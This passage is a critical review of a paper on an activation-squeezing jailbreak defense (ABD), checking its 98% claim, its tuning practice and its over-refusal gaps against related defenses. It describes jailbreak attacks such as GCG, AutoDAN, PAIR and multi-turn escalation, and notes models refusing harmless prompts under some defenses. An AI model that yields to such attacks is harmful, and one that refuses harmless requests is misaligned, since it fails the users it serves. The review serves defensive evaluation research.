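Among their contributions, Gao and colleagues list a defense that penalizes only "targeted samples". Yet they describe no step that selects them. In their diagram of the method, activations pass through the penalty function at every layer that is switched on, and the formula needs only the value x and the layer's settings. MBZUAI's *How jailbreak attacks work and a new way to stop them* (2025), a news article from the university where most of the team works, also mentions no such step. It describes a small penalty inside the boundary and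 a much larger one outside. (The article places benign prompts inside the boundary and harmful ones outside, the reverse of the paper.)

The phrase may mean that a prompt without extreme values passes through almost unchanged. That would be true if αβ is near 1 and most values fall in the untouched range, or if k leaves the ordinary ones unchanged. At the starting settings, however, every treated value loses about half or more of its distance from the mean. Alternatively, the team's software may include a detector that the paper leaves out, in which case the defense results would depend on both the detector and the squeeze.

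The team does not seem to have released the code, which would settle this and reveal the tuned α, β and k. As of May 2026, Gao's homepage linked to code for the six other papers it listed, but for this one it linked only to the paper and the university's article. The paper's ACL Anthology entry has a PDF but no software.

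## How well the defense works

Gao and colleagues ran their main test on 50 requests from AdvBench with two models: Vicuna-7B, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has had more safety training. They gave each model the plain requests and versions of them modified by four attacks, and compared ABD with seven other defenses. The strongest of the seven were SafeDecoding, which uses a specially tuned copy of the model to make refusal words more likely, and Intention Analysis, which has the model state the purpose of a request before answering it. The table shows the DSR, which counts any answer with a refusal phrase as a successful defense.

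| Model and prompts | No defense | ABD | SafeDecoding | Intention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, plain requests | 88% | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B, GCG-Individual | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN | 6% | 44% | 78% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B, PAIR | 30% | 76% | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B, DeepInception | 10% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| **Vicuna-7B, average of four attacks** | 12.5% | 69.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
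| Llama-2, plain requests | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2, GCG-Individual | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2, AutoDAN | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2, PAIR | 72% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-2, DeepInception | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Llama-2, average of four attacks** | 73.5% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

### The 98% claim

The abstract reports an average defense success rate (DSR) of over 98%, with less than 2% impact on the model's general capabilities. The paper doesn't show both results for the same model, since it measures the capability impact only on Vicuna-7B. Average DSR over the four attacks is exactly 98% for Llama-2, 69.5% for Vicuna-7B, and 84% for the two models together. Llama-2 exceeds 98% only if the plain requests count as a fifth attack (98.4%).

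Much of Llama-2's score also comes from its own training, since it refused 73.5% of the attack prompts without any defense. It already refused 98% of the AutoDAN prompts, so ABD had to add only one refusal to reach a perfect score on that attack. Vicuna-7B ends with a lower score, but ABD raises it by 57 percentage points, compared with 24.5 for Llama-2.

Small differences in the table mean little. With 50 requests, each is worth 2 percentage points, and even a perfect score is consistent with a true rate of about 93%. Results also vary between runs. ABD scored 100% against GCG-Individual on Vicuna-7B in the main test, but 93% when Gao and colleagues compared values of w, the weight that balances refusals against the number of treated layers. Both scores were for w = 0.8.

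That comparison of w used the same 50 requests as the main test, which is poor practice because it fits the defense to the test. The effect is probably small, because the comparison covered only plain and GCG-Individual prompts on Vicuna-7B and so could inflate those two results but not the others by much. The 400 requests used to tune ABD exclude the 50 test requests but probably include close variants of them, because AdvBench contains near-duplicates and the 50 come from a subset with the duplicates removed. This also matters little, since the search sets only a few numbers per layer, too few to store individual requests.

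### The larger test and AutoDAN

Gao and colleagues also tested ABD on Vicuna-7B with requests from all of AdvBench and six attacks.

| Prompts | No defense | ABD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| GCG-Universal | 87.5% | 99.7% |
| GCG-Individual | 5.3% | 98.2% |
| COLD-Suffix | 59.9% | 98.0% |
| AdvPrompter | 82.1% | 97.7% |
| PAIR | 28.2% | 91.5% |
| AutoDAN | 2.5% | 20.8% |

ABD averages 86.5% in the paper, including plain requests. Over the six attacks alone, it averages 84.3%, up from 44.2% without a defense. The test isn't independent of the tuning, because ABD was also tuned on 400 of the 520 AdvBench requests.

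Even so, there is good evidence that ABD transfers to attacks it was not tuned on. The tuning search used only GCG-Universal's meaningless strings, yet ABD also works against most of PAIR's readable prompts. In the main test, which used requests from outside the tuning set, ABD raised the defense success rate on Vicuna-7B from 30% to 76% against PAIR and from 10% to 58% against DeepInception.

AutoDAN is the clear exception, and it poses a problem for the theory behind ABD. According to Gao and colleagues, ABD brings the activations of every type of jailbreak inside the ball that stands in for the safety boundary. But with ABD, Vicuna-7B still answered 79% of the AutoDAN prompts without a refusal phrase. If both measurements used the same ABD settings, most AutoDAN prompts get an answer even though their activations are inside the ball, so being inside it is not enough to make the model refuse.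 Either the ball is a poor stand-in for the boundary or refusal also depends on something else.

### Other models

The paper also tests ABD on Qwen-1.5-0.5B, a very small model, and Vicuna-13B. Gao and colleagues say ABD's DSR is nearly 100% on both, but the table in the main text omits the AutoDAN results, which appear only in the appendix.

| Model and prompts | No defense | ABD | Intention Analysis |
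|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain requests | 96% | 98% | 84% |
| Qwen, GCG-Individual | 7% | 98.74% or 89.74% | 45% |
| Qwen, AutoDAN | 14% | 36% | 2% |
| Vicuna-13B, plain requests | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B, GCG-Individual | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN | 14% | 74% | 100% |

The paper gives ABD's score against GCG-Individual on Qwen as 98.74% in the main text and 89.74% in the appendix. The lower figure is almost certainly right. It equals 105 refusals out of 117 prompts, and the undefended score of 6.84% equals 8 out of 117. No whole number of refusals out of 117 gives 98.74%, so someone probably swapped the first two digits.

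Even with the lower figure, ABD has the best GCG-Individual score of the seven defenses the team tried on Qwen. Intention Analysis did badly on this model, perhaps because such a small model can't reliably identify a request's purpose. ABD requires no extra reasoning from the model, which may be an advantage on small models.

Gao and colleagues concede that ABD depends on the model's earlier safety training. They suggest that models with weak safety training, such as Vicuna-7B, have unclear safety boundaries, which makes good settings harder to find. This is plausible, but Vicuna-7B already refuses about 97% of plain AdvBench requests, so its weak results against AutoDAN can't come from a general inability to refuse them.

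### Cost

ABD's main strength is that it has little effect on answer quality or speed. Gao and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B on Just-Eval, a set of 1,000 varied instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The average rating was 3.279 without a defense and 3.332 with ABD. The time per query rose from 2.291 to 2.302 seconds, or about 0.5%.

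The "less than 2%" impact is therefore a slight improvement, although a difference of 0.05 in a single comparison could easily be chance. Helpfulness also rose slightly, from 3.478 to 3.533. That score should have fallen if ABD made Vicuna-7B refuse many ordinary requests, so the result is some evidence that ABD doesn't push every prompt into the region where the model refuses.

Intention Analysis stopped every attack on Vicuna-7B, but its Just-Eval average was only 2.686 and it took 4.284 seconds per query, almost twice as long as the undefended model. Self-Reminder, which adds a safety reminder to the prompt, had nearly the same average DSR as ABD (67.5%), but its Just-Eval average was only 2.240, so ABD is the better choice of the two.

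ABD compares less favorably with SafeDecoding. Vicuna-7B refused 92.5% of the attack prompts with SafeDecoding and 69.5% with ABD. SafeDecoding averaged 3.245 on Just-Eval and took 2.239 seconds per query. On Llama-2, the two defenses have identical scores in every row of the main test. Gao and colleagues rank ABD first on an overall score, but that score combines only speed and answer quality, and SafeDecoding's is the same to three decimal places (0.514).

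ABD's remaining advantage is that it needs no second, specially trained model, but it does need a search for settings on each new model. The searches that compared values of w each ran for 2,000 steps with at least 15 prompts per step, so each required at least 30,000 answers. The team rates ABD as easy to deploy and SafeDecoding as hard, apparently without counting this search.

### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

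Just-Eval consists mostly of ordinary instructions, so it is a weak test of over-refusal. A defense could leave the answers to those instructions intact and still make the model refuse harmless questions about sensitive topics, such as what methamphetamine does to the body. Gao and colleagues report no test with such questions.

Several later papers on defenses that act on activations include a test for over-refusal. None of the papers discussed below includes ABD in its main comparison, so all the ABD scores here come from the team that built it. The later results come from different models, attacks and judges, so their scores can't be ranked against ABD's. They do show that a general test of ability can miss severe over-refusal.

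*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adds two vectors to the activations, one that pushes towards refusal and one that pushes towards compliance. The strength of each depends on where the prompt's activation lies. ("Adaptive" refers to this adjustment, not to attackers who adapt.) On Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer raised the average DSR over seven attacks from 38% to 92%, as judged by GPT-4o. It also raised the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model fully answered, from 94% to 98%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the DSR rose from 41% to 92%, but the share of these harmless prompts that the model fully answered fell from 95% to 91%. Without the compliance vector, the DSR on Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 92%, but the model fully answered only 74% of the harmless prompts.

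In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking, an earlier method that trains a model to divert its internal representations of harmful content, also makes models refuse too many harmless prompts. They attribute this to harmless prompts whose representations lie close to those of harmful ones. Their method adds a training objective that pushes the two groups apart, so that the model forms a clearer boundary instead of relying on its existing one, as ABD does.

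ASGuard shows the same trade-off with a much narrower target. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied an attack that puts a harmful request into the past tense. They identified the attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that help the attack succeed, and learned how to rescale their outputs. They then trained the model to refuse with this rescaling in place, and removed it afterwards.

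The table compares three of these defenses with the undefended model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. An AlpacaEval win rate of 50% means the answers are as good as the original model's.

| Defense and model | Attack success | General ability | Harmless prompts refused or not fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSteer without its compliance vector, Llama-3.1-8B | 62% → 8% | AlpacaEval 50% → 46% | 6% → 26% |
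| Circuit breaking, Llama-3-8B | 58.5% → 16.5% | MMLU 68.3% → 67.7% | 8% → 36% |
| ASGuard, Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 8% | MMLU 68.2% → 68.2% | 29% → 67% |

In all three cases, general ability changed far less than over-refusal, so we can't tell from ABD's good Just-Eval score how it treats harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Over-refusal can sometimes be avoided. X-Boundary matched circuit breaking's attack result in the table while refusing 8% of the same harmless prompts. On another set of harmless prompts, however, it raised refusals from 14% to 29%.

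Adjusting the defense to each prompt may reduce over-refusal. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rescales what one layer adds to the activation, based on how far the spread of the model's attention departs from its spread while reading the prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, TERM reached an average DSR of 97% and refused 1.4% of harmless prompts. Without that comparison, the DSR was still 94%, but over-refusal rose to 78%. ABD uses the same penalty function for every prompt, so it has no comparable safeguard, although the function changes extreme values more than ordinary ones.

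A defense's effect can also vary widely within one family of models. TERM raised the DSR from 45% to 87% on Qwen3-1.7B but only from 67% to 68% on Qwen3-8B. ABD's results on four models are therefore a weak basis for predicting how well it would work on others.

### Attackers who adapt

Gao and colleagues report no test in which an attacker adapts to ABD. Attackers change their methods once they meet a defense, and a test with fixed prompts can't show how well the defense works against the new methods. Most of the attack prompts in ABD's larger test appear to be ones the team had already used to map the undefended model. The team expects ABD to lead to new attacks, and suggests tuning it on random changes to prompts instead of on one particular attack.

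*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) reports such a test of a defense with a similar aim. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) trains a model so that a jailbreak prompt produces nearly the same activations as the plain harmful request behind it. ACT compares the activations at the last few tokens before the answer, which are the same in both prompts. Each jailbreak prompt therefore has its own target, whereas ABD pulls values towards one average per layer.

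The team trained a separate attacker model against each version of five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The attacker had 40 attempts at each request, and a single success counted as a break. The team scored the attempts with StrongReject, an automatic judge that grades how far an answer fulfills the harmful request. The attackers succeeded on 88% to 100% of requests against undefended models and on 0% to 33% against models with ACT. ACT lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points. The team did not test attackers with direct access to the model's internals.

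The same experiment shows that fixed prompts can understate a model's vulnerability. Shah and colleagues compared ACT with a method that trains the model's written output instead of its activations. With that method, fixed attack prompts succeeded on 14% of requests to Gemma-4-E4B, but the trained attacker succeeded on 57%. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of attempts, but real attackers can also try many times. ABD's high scores against GCG and PAIR could likewise fall against a trained attacker.

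### Longer conversations and newer models

Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested ABD only on single prompts. An attacker can work up to a harmful request over several messages, none of which needs to be openly harmful. They suggest that ABD could use earlier messages to compute its averages, or become stricter as a conversation turns dangerous, but they have not tested either idea.

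Lu and colleagues trained with X-Boundary on multi-turn conversations, then tested it against three multi-turn attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the attacks' success rates fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, from 25% to 1%, and from 34% to 10%. This shows that changing a model's internal representations can help in longer conversations, but X-Boundary retrains the model, unlike ABD, which leaves the weights unchanged.

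The ABD study tested models from 2023 and early 2024, and none of them is a reasoning model. A reasoning model may recognize a request as harmful but then reason its way to answering it. ACT's results suggest that a change at the end of the prompt can still work despite such reasoning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the reasoning of ACT-trained models with text that argued for complying, the models still refused at least 98% of the jailbreak prompts. But ACT retrains the model, and Gao's team has not shown that ABD's simpler squeeze on activations would have the same effect.
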